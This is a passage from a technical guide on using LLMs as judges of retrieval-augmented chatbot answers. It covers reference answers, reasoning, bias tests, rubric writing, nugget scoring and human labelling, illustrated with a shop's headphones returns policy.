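Batching criteria into one call made little difference on deep research. On coding, every judge tested lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points. A shop with short answers can try one call for everything and switch to separate calls if the verdicts get worse. Separate calls won't fix unclear criteria. Under Elastic's prompt, an answer scores 0.5 for faithfulness if it has one minor unsupported claim and 0 if it has at least one, so an answer that invents a prepaid label could get either score.

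### With or without a reference answer

Test sets usually include reference answers, which aren't available for a live chatbot. A reference helps most when there is only one right answer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as judges of outputs averaging more than 9,000 tokens. References raised average accuracy from 55% to 82% when the judges checked the final answers of long worked solutions, but only from 53% to 59% overall. Adding a rubric to the reference gave 58%, so more guidance didn't always help.

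A match with the reference is good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is weaker evidence that it's wrong. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judging 624 answers against references produced 5 wrong acceptances and 66 wrong rejections, mostly because the references were incomplete. A second check against the documents can identify many of the wrongly rejected answers.

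A reference can also distract the judge when many answers would be acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that giving a judge the source article made its complaints about news summaries more precise. Adding a correct reference summary then removed 82% of that gain.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that judges marked more accurately when given the official solution as a reference. GPT-5.2's average error fell from 13% to 8% of the available marks. But when the researchers supplied a deliberately false solution, judges gave some correct student answers almost no marks.

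Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Against the Reference* that many judges followed their own knowledge even when asked to grade only by the reference. They tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 96% to 36%, while GPT-5's fell only from 98% to 95%.

This probably happens because judges override a reference when it contradicts something they learned well in training, and otherwise follow it. A judge won't have learned a small shop's exchange period in training, so it would probably accept an outdated reference. A judge grading medical answers might reject a new guideline because it learned the old one.

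### Agreeing with people as people do

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 LLM judges with human graders. The 1,994 answers came from four language models, with and without retrieved documents, and the questions covered Wikipedia, technical support and company files, among other material. Three trained annotators compared each answer with a reference and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The judges did the same without seeing the retrieved passages, so the results don't show which judge is best at checking groundedness.

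A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 of the 54 managed this. Correlation misses consistent harshness, because a judge that scores every answer 0.3 too low can still correlate perfectly. Han and colleagues therefore also calculated each judge's kappa with the annotators:

z = (judge's average kappa with people − people's average kappa with each other) / standard deviation of people's kappas

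Han and colleagues called a judge human-like if z was between −1 and 1, and 23 judges qualified, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo. Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Bagel 34B scored above 1, which they called "super-consistent". GPT-4o and GPT-5 Chat passed the correlation test but failed this one.

A small difference in z is a poor reason to choose one judge over another, because the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators and the kappas are very close together. The 27 passing judges had kappas of 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.80 among the annotators. Qwen2.5-32B passed with 0.753, while Mixtral 8x7B failed with 0.754. Mixtral 8x22B also wrote some of the answers it graded, which could help it if judges favour their own model family.

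A judge that agrees with people more than they agree with each other isn't necessarily more accurate. Suppose three people grade 100 answers. They all make the same mistake on 10 of them, and on the other 90 each person errs independently 10% of the time. Two people then agree on about 84 answers. A judge that is right on all 100 agrees with each person on about 81. A less accurate judge, which shares the 10 common mistakes and is right on the rest, agrees with each person on about 91.

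Han and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their benchmark whether a super-consistent judge is more reliable or just ignores subtleties. Finding out would require answers whose correct grades don't depend on the benchmark's annotators.

### With or without written reasoning

Reasoning alone doesn't make a judge reliable. The best judge Xu and colleagues tested on context-based grading in 2025 was o1, a reasoning model, and it still failed on nearly half of the pairs. Newer results are mixed, but they suggest where reasoning is useful.

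- *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested how well judges rank answers by whether they follow instructions. Turning off reasoning lowered the correlation with the correct ranking by 11–18% for Qwen3-32B and 6–33% for GLM-4.6.
- On Chen and colleagues' long outputs, turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3-32B's overall accuracy from 58% to 53%, though it helped on one set of research reports.
- Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, gave small judges a reference and compared one-word verdicts with long reasoning. For 8 of 13 judges, the quick verdict was better on mathematics, but reasoning was better on general questions. On one set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B from 71% to 95%.
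- In Lee and colleagues' test with wrong science references, the ordinary Qwen3-30B lost 49 points and the reasoning version only 14.

Reasoning seems to add little when the judge only has to match a final answer, and more when it has to interpret text. Checking whether "them" means opened headphones is closer to interpreting text. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) also reports that a reasoning model, o3-mini-high, was often the best of three judges of RAG answers, but the three judges were different models. None of the newer tests compares the same judge with and without reasoning on RAG answers. I'd be wary of a general rule, so I suggest trying the judge both ways on a labelled sample and paying for reasoning only if it helps.

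Another use of extra computation is to run the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. Peng and colleagues found that three to five votes gave most of the gain. More votes can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

### How much of the context to show

For checking groundedness, giving the judge the source text matters more than paying for a better judge. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold. The judges' balanced accuracy at spotting unsupported claims was 57–59% without the source and 78–80% with it.

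In one case, a chatbot wrongly said that its passages didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge given only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it pointed to a price range in one of them. Without the policy, a judge would find the shop's "Our policy doesn't cover opened headphones" just as hard to catch.

The judge may not need the full source, though. When given only the 11% of the source most relevant to the claims, it still caught 98% of the errors it had caught with the full source. Mixing the source with ten irrelevant documents lowered performance by 2 to 5 percentage points. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false alarms by about 14%. Kumar and colleagues also set numerical predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met their targets, so these smaller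 effects need checking on your own data.

I would not trim the context for completeness or abstention checks. A selector that looks for text similar to "You have 14 days" might drop the sentence about refunds, which the answer left out. Those checks also need the customer's question, even though Kumar and colleagues found that showing it didn't improve error detection.

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested newer judges with the full passages. They changed a fact in the passages, had models answer from the changed version, and asked GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to find errors in the answers using the original passages. The judges caught 85% of answers that stated the false fact, but only 67% of those that gave both the true and the false version.

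They also flagged about a third of the refusals that avoided the false fact. These flags may be correct even though they look like false alarms, because human reviewers checked 25 apparent false alarms from across the study and confirmed none of them. Some refusals are wrong because the context does contain the answer, so it is safer to ask the judge directly whether the context answers the question than to ask only for factual errors.

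### Testing for position and length bias

Position bias means that a judge's choice depends on which answer comes first. Chen and colleagues found that when judges had no rubric or reference, swapping the order of two pieces of creative writing reversed 79% of GPT-4o-mini's choices and 11% of Kimi K2.6's. Kimi's rate rose to 23% on medical reviews, so the bias also depends on the task.

Running each labelled pair in both orders tests a judge for position bias. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits a judge only when it is right in both orders, as ContextualJudgeBench does, because a judge can also be consistently wrong. For live use, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends treating a verdict that changes with the order as a tie or sending it to a person.

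A judge with length bias rewards extra text. Li and colleagues test for this by padding the worse answer to about twice its length with irrelevant text that doesn't contradict it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the better answer both before and after padding in 85% of 245 hard pairs, while GPT-4o did so in 20%. These rates would be higher on ordinary pairs, because the researchers selected pairs that at least one of their judges got wrong.

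The padding test also works for a judge that grades single answers. If you add a true paragraph about unopened speakers to "You have 14 days", the answer still doesn't mention the refund, so the judge's completeness verdict shouldn't change.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests cutting the longer answer to 120% of the shorter one's length. That would be a bad idea for the shop, because if the shorter answer were "You have 14 days", the complete answer would be cut to "We can't refund opened".

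### Similar scores, different failures

Li and colleagues evaluate judges under eight conditions. Four cover content errors: invented facts, reversed logic, overclaiming and omissions. Three test whether style, length or order changes a correct choice, and the last tests whether the explanation supports the verdict. The table shows some of their results on 139 hard pairs built without reference to the judges' earlier errors.

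| Judge | Overall | Invented facts | Omissions | Correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 81% | 37% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 77% | 33% | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68% | 56% | 57% | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 27% | 52% | 39% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 scores only two points higher than Llama-3.3-70B overall, but it is much better at catching invented facts, while Llama appears better at catching omissions. A shop worried about incomplete answers such as "You have 14 days" might therefore prefer Llama. It should first test both judges on its own incomplete answers, because the omission scores come from only 30 pairs and the margins of error overlap.

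### A selection table

Small models make it practical to judge private documents locally. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 gave correct one-word verdicts 90% of the time when it had a reference answer. It ranked only ninth at scoring whole conversations, so the 90% result doesn't show that it judges open-ended answers well.

The table gives starting points, which can be combined when several rows apply. For example, a clinic with private records could run separate checks on a local model and send uncertain cases to staff.

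| Situation | Starting set-up | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, low stakes, user waiting | One call for all criteria, full retrieved context, little or no reasoning | Whether separate calls or reasoning catch more errors |
| Short answers, high stakes | One criterion per call, reasoning on, three votes, split votes to a person | False-accept rate on the most harmful errors |
| Long reports, no rush | One criterion per call, relevant numbered passages for support checks, full context for omissions | Accuracy on the longest reports and on padded ones |
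| Documents must stay private | An open model on your own hardware | Accuracy on each kind of fault, since small models vary widely |
| Test set with short reference answers | A quick verdict against the reference, then a check of mismatches against the documents | Whether the references are complete and current |
| Several drafts to rank | Grade each separately, then compare ties in both orders | Reversals after swapping and padding |

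## Writing a rubric that different judges apply the same way

All of these set-ups need a rubric, and changing the judge doesn't fix a vague one. If the rubric's criterion is that an answer be "accurate and helpful", one judge may pass "You have 14 days" because it is true, and another may fail it because the customer will expect money back. Both have applied the rubric correctly, because it has no rule for answers that are true but misleading.

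### One reading or many opinions

Human data labellers have the same problem. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes two kinds of labelling instructions. Labellers give their own views under descriptive guidelines, but under prescriptive guidelines they all apply one specified view, whether or not they share it.

In an experiment to show the difference, 60 people labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They worked in three groups of 20, each with different instructions. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two graders.

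| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, given a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking people to apply criteria didn't improve agreement when they had only a short definition. They seem to have relied on their own views, since they disagreed about much the same posts as the first group. A rubric that defines "grounded" only as "supported by the context" may well have the same problem. However, the experiment tested people, not LLM judges, and high agreement doesn't show that the guidelines set the boundary in the right place.

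A shop deciding whether to send an answer needs a prescriptive rubric, because it has one returns policy and wants it applied the same way every time. Descriptive instructions suit a question such as whether a refusal sounds rude, where the shop wants to know how customers react. It should ask a range of customers and keep their individual ratings, because if a third of them find the message rude, a majority vote would hide that. Röttger and colleagues warn most strongly against failing to choose between the two approaches, which produces labels that neither record opinions properly nor follow one policy.

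Disagreement under a descriptive rubric may reflect a real difference of opinion, but under a prescriptive one it means that a judge has misapplied a rule or that the rules have a gap. It is easier to tell which if judges cite the rule behind each verdict, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes for human annotators. If two judges cite the same rule but reach different verdicts, the rule may be unclear. If they cite different rules, the rubric may need to specify which takes priority.

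No rubric settles every case. Röttger and colleagues note that the guidelines for Facebook's moderators ran to 300 pages, and that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. A team can instead settle the cases that come up often or have serious consequences.

### Rewriting "accurate and helpful, 1 to 5"

Suppose the shop starts with this rubric: "The answer is accurate and helpful. Score it from 1 to 5."

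"Accurate" could mean true or supported by the retrieved passages, so the first step is to specify what evidence the judge should use. The judge should check the answer only against the retrieved policy passages, not against consumer law or what other shops do. It should use the customer's question only to work out what the answer is about, for instance that "them" means opened headphones.

Next, the rubric has to define support. A rubric that accepts only what the passages state outright would fail even the complete answer, because the policy mentions "audio products" and not headphones, while one that accepts anything that plausibly follows would also pass guesses. A workable rule is that a claim may reword the policy and rely on ordinary word meanings and arithmetic, but not on any other added fact. Under this rule, "two weeks" is an acceptable rewording of "14 days". "You have until 15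 March" fails, even if the customer mentions buying the headphones on 1 March, because neither passage specifies whether the 14 days run from purchase or from delivery.

"Accurate and helpful" also joins two requirements, and "helpful" covers several more. In *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), legal experts wrote 12,337 criteria for grading answers to Chinese legal questions. Each criterion had to test one thing, allow only a yes or a no, and not overlap with the others. The shop can split "helpful" into three such questions: Does the answer say whether a refund is possible? Does it say whether an exchange is possible? Does it give the time limit?

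Each criterion should be worded so that a "yes" always counts in the answer's favor. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a medical criterion that an answer meets only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Given an answer made up entirely of follow-up questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that it failed the criterion, then marked the criterion as met.

A rubric also needs rules for conflicting passages and partial answers. The two passages in the headphones example don't conflict, because they cover different goods, but an old help page might give 14 days and a new one 7. If neither passage shows which is current, the shop could accept only an answer that mentions both periods and refers the customer to staff. A partial answer such as "You have 14 days" could mean 14 days to exchange the headphones, which is true, or 14 days to get a refund, which is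 false. The rubric below has the judge check whether the passages support the words as written and count the missing detail under the questions about refunds and exchanges, so that one fault doesn't fail two criteria.

The finished rubric might look like this. Its examples concern an imaginary policy under which the shop exchanges opened kettles within 7 days but doesn't refund them. Using the headphones answers as examples would give away the verdicts the shop wants to test.

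| | Question | Example of yes | Example of no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the response answer if the passages cover the customer's case, and say that they don't if they don't? | "You have a week." | "Our policy doesn't mention opened kettles." |
| 2 | Do the passages support every claim in the response? | "You can swap it within a week." | "You can swap it within a week if you bring the box." |
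| 3 | Does the response say whether the customer can get a refund? | "You can only exchange it." | "You can exchange it." |
| 4 | Does the response say whether the customer can exchange the item? | "You can swap it." | "We can't refund it." |
| 5 | Does the response give the time limit for each refund or exchange the policy allows? | "You have a week." | "You can swap it if you're quick." |

The judge also gets these rules:

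- Use only the policy passages as evidence. Wording may differ from theirs, and ordinary word meanings and arithmetic are fine, but nothing else may be added.
- If passages give different rules for the same goods and don't show which is current, only a response that reports both and refers the customer to staff gets a yes on question 2.
- Questions 3 to 5 ask whether the information is there. Whether it is right belongs to question 2. The response doesn't have to give reasons.
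- Answer "cannot assess" only if part of the passages or the response is missing or unreadable, and say which part. If the policy is silent on a claim, the claim is unsupported.
- If question 1 gets a no, stop and reject. If the response correctly says the policy doesn't cover the case, skip questions 3 to 5.
- Pass the response only if every question that applies gets a yes. Send any "cannot assess" to a member of staff.

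The two errors Peng and colleagues saw most often were accepting partial evidence and adding requirements. The near miss in question 3, "You can exchange it", and the rule about reasons help prevent these errors.

"Cannot assess" needs a narrow definition because otherwise judges will use it for every hard case. A judge that uses it whenever the policy doesn't mention something would send the answer with the invented prepaid label to staff instead of rejecting it.

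The table shows grades for the four headphones answers under both rubrics. The scores from 1 to 5 are invented, but two sensible graders could easily give them.

| Answer | Vague, grader A | Vague, grader B | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted: "You have 30 days to return them for a refund." | 1 | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Reject |
| Complete: "We can't refund opened headphones, but you can exchange them within 14 days." | 5 | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
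| Incomplete: "You have 14 days." | 4 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Reject |
| Wrong abstention: "Our policy doesn't cover opened headphones." | 1 | 3 | No | – | – | – | – | Reject |

Grader B sees "30 days" and "refund" in the policy, gives the false promise a 3, and ranks it above the incomplete answer. Grader A ranks the incomplete answer higher. If the pass mark is 4, the incomplete answer reaches the customer only under grader A. The new rubric leaves graders much less room to disagree like this, and the pattern of answers also helps the shop choose a fix.

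If the shop decides that a number of days fully answers "how long", it can drop questions 3 and 4, and "You have 14 days" will pass.

### What experiments on wording have found

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, changed the rubrics given to two judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, and compared the results with existing human grades. The judges graded school essays and checked whether a model's output followed its instructions. The table shows Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two graders rank the same items (1 is the same order, 0 is no relation). The essay results are for word choice on one writing task, where GPT-4o's agreement with the human grades rose most.

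| Task and judge | All criteria in one call | One call per criterion | One call per criterion, with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Essays, Llama | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Instructions, GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Instructions, Llama | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Asking each yes-or-no question in a separate call helped a great deal on instructions, because judges that answered all the questions together leaned heavily towards "yes". On essays, separate calls helped less and sometimes hurt. Examples and context helped GPT-4o on every essay criterion but helped Llama less reliably. Neither judge gained much from them on instructions, probably because the instruction examples came with different questions, whereas the example essays answered the same writing task as the essay under review. A judge grading answers about returns should therefore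 gain more from examples about returning a kettle than from examples about delivery times.

Breaking a rubric into parts didn't always help. GPT-4o mostly agreed better with people on single criteria than on the overall score when the overall essay rubric was long and complicated, but the overall score did about as well or better when that rubric was simple. Huynh and colleagues also suspect that strict ways of combining criteria reduce agreement. They counted one essay as better than another only if it was at least as good on every criterion, so a single disputed criterion could change the result. The shop's rule that every question needs a yes has the same weakness, which is a good reason to leave out any question where a no wouldn't justify rejecting the answer.

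Both judges are now old, and neither task involves retrieved documents. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to RAG. It contains 2,593 criteria for reports by systems that search the web, and nine experts graded 303 of the reports. Adding a few short examples to a criterion, as in "(e.g., this, that)", raised the F1 score between judge and experts by 0.01 to 0.03, depending on which system wrote the reports. Having a language model expand the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples lowered the score by about 0.20, from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56.

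Sharma and colleagues attribute this very large drop to changes in meaning and emphasis. If the shop asked a model to improve question 3, the model might return "Does the response clearly and empathetically explain the refund position, including any relevant conditions?" This sounds more thorough, but the response "You can only exchange them." would fail it.

Lightly rewording a rubric seems safe. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Opus 5.5 was told not to add anything new when it rewrote the rubrics of three benchmarks, and agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on each. A team can use a model to tidy its rubric if someone checks that every criterion still means the same thing.

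Sharma and colleagues also compared two grades per criterion (met or not met) with three (met, partly met or not met). F1 was 0.72–0.76 with two grades and 0.53–0.57 with three. Some of the gap arises because three grades are harder to match than two, but graders can also differ on what counts as "partly met". If partly meeting a criterion matters, it is better to split the criterion, as questions 3 and 4 do.

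### Asking the judge to quote its evidence

A judge can follow a clear rubric and still claim to have found something that isn't in the text. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tackle this with a three-stage method called RULERS:

1. A language model turns the human rubric into a checklist with rules for what counts as evidence. The checklist is then frozen and used unchanged for every text.
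2. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text. Software checks that the evidence obeys the rules.
3. A statistical model, fitted on 200 texts that people have scored, converts the marks into a score on the human scale.

They tested each stage's contribution by removing it, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The figures are quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

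| Version | Student essays | Summaries | Essays by English learners | Sentences written from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Without the frozen checklist | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Without cited evidence | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Without the final match to the spread of human scores | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Requiring evidence raised agreement by 0.02 to 0.05. Each gain is small enough to be chance, though all four results were increases. The full method did much better than asking for a score directly, which gave an agreement of 0.46 on the student essays. Fitting the direct scores to the human scale in the same way raised agreement only to 0.54, so the checklist and the evidence probably account for much of the remaining gap. The comparison is slightly uneven because the full method gives the statistical model several marks per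 text, while direct scoring gives it one.

It is still worth asking judges for quotations, because they make verdicts quick to check. A staff member who sees "unsupported" next to "We'll email you a prepaid label" can check the verdict in seconds. Software can confirm that a quotation exists, but not that it supports the verdict. For example, a judge could pass the false promise of a refund while correctly quoting the 30-day rule.

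A judge also can't quote something the answer leaves out. If the judge answers "no" to question 3, the shop could ask it to quote the policy sentence about refunds and state that nothing in the answer corresponds to it. Staff can then check both the policy and the answer.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that if the original rubric is vague or incomplete, the frozen checklist may be too. For example, if the rubric were only "accurate and helpful", every judge would apply the same unclear standard.

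### Listing the facts an answer must contain

The shop's five questions work for any returns query. For a fixed set of test questions, the shop can also list the facts each answer should contain. Researchers call these facts nuggets. The method dates from the 2003 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), part of a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

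Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe how TREC applied it to RAG systems in 2024. An assessor reads the relevant documents and lists short facts. The assessor marks each one "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is useful but not essential. A person or a model then decides whether each answer fully contains each fact, partly contains it or lacks it. The main score ignores partial matches:

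strict vital score = vital nuggets fully present in the answer / all vital nuggets

One query was about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. Of four vital facts shown for one answer, a model labeled two as fully present (that the rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans, and that their involvement was crucial to the trade's scale), one as partly present and one as missing. The strict score on those four is 2/4, or 50%.

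For the headphones question, the vital facts could be that the customer can exchange the headphones, that the limit is 14 days, and that there is no refund. The 30-day refund for unopened goods could be labelled "okay" or left out. The complete answer then scores 3/3 and "You have 14 days" scores 1/3. The judge no longer has to find the relevant rule in the policy, because the list contains it.

Assessors needed about two and a half hours per query to write a list from scratch, or about an hour to correct one drafted by a model. They had to read many web documents for each query, so a shop whose answer is in two short passages would need far less time. The lists also go out of date when the shop's policy changes.

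Language models can do some of this work. Pradeep and colleagues compared a fully automatic version with one in which people corrected the lists and did the matching. The two versions ranked systems very similarly (tau of 0.89), but agreed much less when ranking answers to a single query (average tau of 0.49). The single-query average rose to 0.66 when people corrected the lists and a model did only the matching. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the automatic version can compare systems but isn't good enough to find faults in individual answers. A shop should therefore have people write or correct the lists, and be cautious about acting on any one score.

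The middle grade, "partial support", was also a problem here. On the same corrected lists and the same answers, people gave this grade in 6.6% of cases and the model gave it in 18.7%. The prompt defined it only as a fact that the answer "partially captured", so each judge had to decide what counted as partial.

The score also doesn't reflect anything the answer adds. "You can exchange them within 14 days, not refund them, and we'll email you a prepaid label" scores 100% because it contains all three vital facts, even though the prepaid label isn't one of them. TREC therefore checks support separately. Assessors compare each sentence with the first document it cites and grade the support as full, partial or none (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*).

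Even these definitions don't clearly cover a claim that gets a condition wrong. "Full" means the document supports everything in the sentence, "partial" means it supports some of it, and "none" means the document is completely irrelevant. One example is "You have 30 days to return them for a refund", citing the 30-day rule. The rule is relevant and mentions 30 days and a refund, so one assessor could choose "partial" and another "none". A separate grade for contradiction, or an instruction to treat any claim with a wrong condition as unsupported, would remove the ambiguity.

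### Judges that keep their own definition

An LLM judge may follow what it learned in training even when the rubric contradicts it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested this with 13 models that judged whether user requests were safe. They changed the definition of "unsafe" in the prompt, for example by declaring every mention of sexual content unsafe and every mention of self-harm safe. On a set of requests in four languages, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts but changed about 5%.

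The judges were about as accurate with no definition as with the ordinary one. A judge can therefore agree well with people without using the rubric, if the rubric happens to match what the judge would have done anyway.

The judges could follow unusual rules when these didn't clash with their training. When the prompt defined only ball sports as unsafe, most of them got every case right. But some, including the Claude models, misjudged 15–45% of the requests that were dangerous in the ordinary sense but had nothing to do with sport.

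When Alloula and colleagues changed the labels to "1" and "2" and removed the word "safety", the judges responded more than twice as strongly to the changed definitions, but still did not follow them fully.

Safety is probably an extreme case, since developers train models heavily on it. But Lee and colleagues found something similar for facts in their test with wrong reference answers. Many judges may also fail to follow at least one rule in the shop's rubric, which counts a true claim as unsupported if it comes from outside the policy. If the chatbot adds that consumer law gives online buyers a right to return goods, a judge may mark the claim as supported because it is true.

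The shop can test for this by reversing the rule. It takes answers that contain true claims from outside the policy, grades them under the normal rubric and again under one that accepts such claims, and counts how many verdicts change. If hardly any do, the judge isn't using the rule. The shop can then try another judge or neutral labels, such as "A" and "B" instead of "faithful" and "hallucinated". Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing another judge, because Alloula and colleagues found no consistent link between a judge's accuracy and how well it adapted.

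Wording may also influence verdicts in less obvious ways. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a classifier could predict judges' verdicts better than chance from the rubric text, without seeing the answer. This is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because some criteria are harder to meet than others, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the text.

### Totals that hide a serious fault

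Rubrics with many criteria usually end in a total or a percentage, which can undo the work of writing the criteria carefully. Suppose the chatbot says, "You can exchange them within 14 days or get a refund within 30." Under the shop's rubric, this answer gets a yes on every question except the second, so it scores 80%. The answer "You have 14 days" gets three out of five, or 60%. Averaging therefore gives the higher score to the answer that promises a refund the shop doesn't give.

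Sharma and colleagues separate mandatory criteria from optional ones because an overall score of 60% can mean either that an answer fails a core requirement or that it is sound but unpolished. Weighting the criteria reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The LexRubric experts could give a criterion anything from −10 to +10 points, but with an average of 19 criteria per question, enough small successes can still outweigh a dangerous error. When deciding whether to send an answer, a system should reject any answer that fails a mandatory criterion and use the optional criteria only to rank the rest.

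### A precise rubric for the wrong thing

Clear criteria are easiest to write for things that are easy to check. If a shop's rubric asked only whether the answer mentions a number of days, judges would agree almost perfectly, but they would also pass an answer that falsely promises a 30-day refund. Han and Kim found a milder version of this problem. On one benchmark, an automatic method for clarifying disputed criteria made judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

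Length can also affect scores. Sharma and colleagues found that longer reports from two of the three systems scored somewhat higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28. That may be fair, because a longer report can include more of what the rubric requires. But if a rubric lists only required facts, an answer loses no points for burying them in unnecessary text. A customer who has to read four paragraphs to learn that there is no refund may give up before reaching that fact. The problem gets worse if the shop also uses the rubric to train the chatbot, because training can reinforce faults that the criteria miss.

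The shop can look for such faults by grading answers whose quality it already knows. LexRubric scored answers from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family, and flagged any question where the scores didn't follow the models' expected order or barely differed. Legal experts then reviewed the proposed repairs, and LexRubric dropped questions that still didn't separate good answers from bad ones. The shop can do this more directly by having experienced staff, without looking at the rubric, choose 20 answers they would be happy to send and 20 they would be embarrassed by. If an embarrassing answer passes, the shop should first check whether the judge applied the rubric correctly. If the judge did, the shop needs to add or replace a criterion.

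## Testing the judge and the rubric against human labels

Checking forty answers picked by staff can expose a bad criterion, but it doesn't measure how often the judge will be wrong on the answers the chatbot actually writes. To measure that, the shop needs people to grade a larger sample of those answers with the same rubric, so it can compare their verdicts with the judge's.

### Collecting the labels

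1. Draw answers at random from the chatbot's logs, with the customer's question and the retrieved passages. Then add extra answers that are likely to be bad, such as ones that led to complaints or that a detector flagged. Record which group each answer came from.
2. Have two people who know the policy grade every answer independently. Don't show them the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form did show it, which pulls the labels towards the judge.
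3. Calculate how well the two people agree, then settle their disputes, with a third person if necessary. If a dispute comes from a gap in the rubric, fix the rubric and regrade the answers it affects.
4. Split the answers into a development set and a test set, keeping near-identical questions together. Han and Kim split their data by article or conversation for the same reason. Use the development set to revise the prompt, the rubric and the pass mark.
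5. Once those are final, run the judge on the test set and calculate its true-accept and false-accept rates. If you then change the judge because of the results, you need new test answers.

### How well people agree

A kappa of 0.6 between a judge and a person can be good or bad, depending on how well people agree with each other. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), two experts and three LLM judges graded answers to 101 finance and law tasks, marking whether each answer met each criterion in a rubric written by professionals.

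| Grader | Average kappa with an expert |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |
| The other expert | 0.589 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini therefore agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did, which is a good result for questions this hard. But if two members of the shop's staff reach a kappa of 0.85 on returns questions, a judge that reaches 0.60 performs badly.

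A judge's kappa with each expert can be higher than the experts' kappa with each other. Suppose good and bad labels are equally common and the experts make mistakes independently and at the same rate. A judge that is always right would then have a kappa with each expert equal to the square root of the experts' kappa with each other, or about 0.77 here. Settled labels should contain fewer mistakes than one person's labels, so they make a fairer test.

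People who approve of a rubric can still apply it differently. In a separate check, independent experts accepted 93.9% of PRBench's criteria as valid. The shop should therefore have people grade answers with its rubric, because asking them only to read it and comment won't reveal most disagreements.

### How precisely the labels fix the two rates

Suppose the test set contains 200 bad answers and the judge passes 60 of them. The false-accept rate is 30%, with a margin of error of

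1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) = 0.064

or about 6 points either way. That is still quite wide. With a true-accept rate of 90%, the precision ceiling on the hard questions from earlier, where 30% of samples are acceptable, could be anywhere from 52% to 62%. Halving the margin takes four times as many bad answers, and with only 50 of them it is about 13 points.

If a fifth of the chatbot's answers are bad, the shop has to label about 1,000 random answers to find 200 bad ones. Adding suspected failures finds them faster, but it distorts the rates if the judge does better or worse on those answers than on others. Here is an example with 10,000 answers in the log:

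| Group | In the log | Labelled | Bad | Bad but passed | Log answers per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected failures | 2,000 | 300 | 150 | 30 | 6.67 |
| All others | 8,000 | 400 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

Simply adding up the labels gives a false-accept rate of 50 out of 200, or 25%. To correct this, multiply each count by the number of log answers that each label represents:

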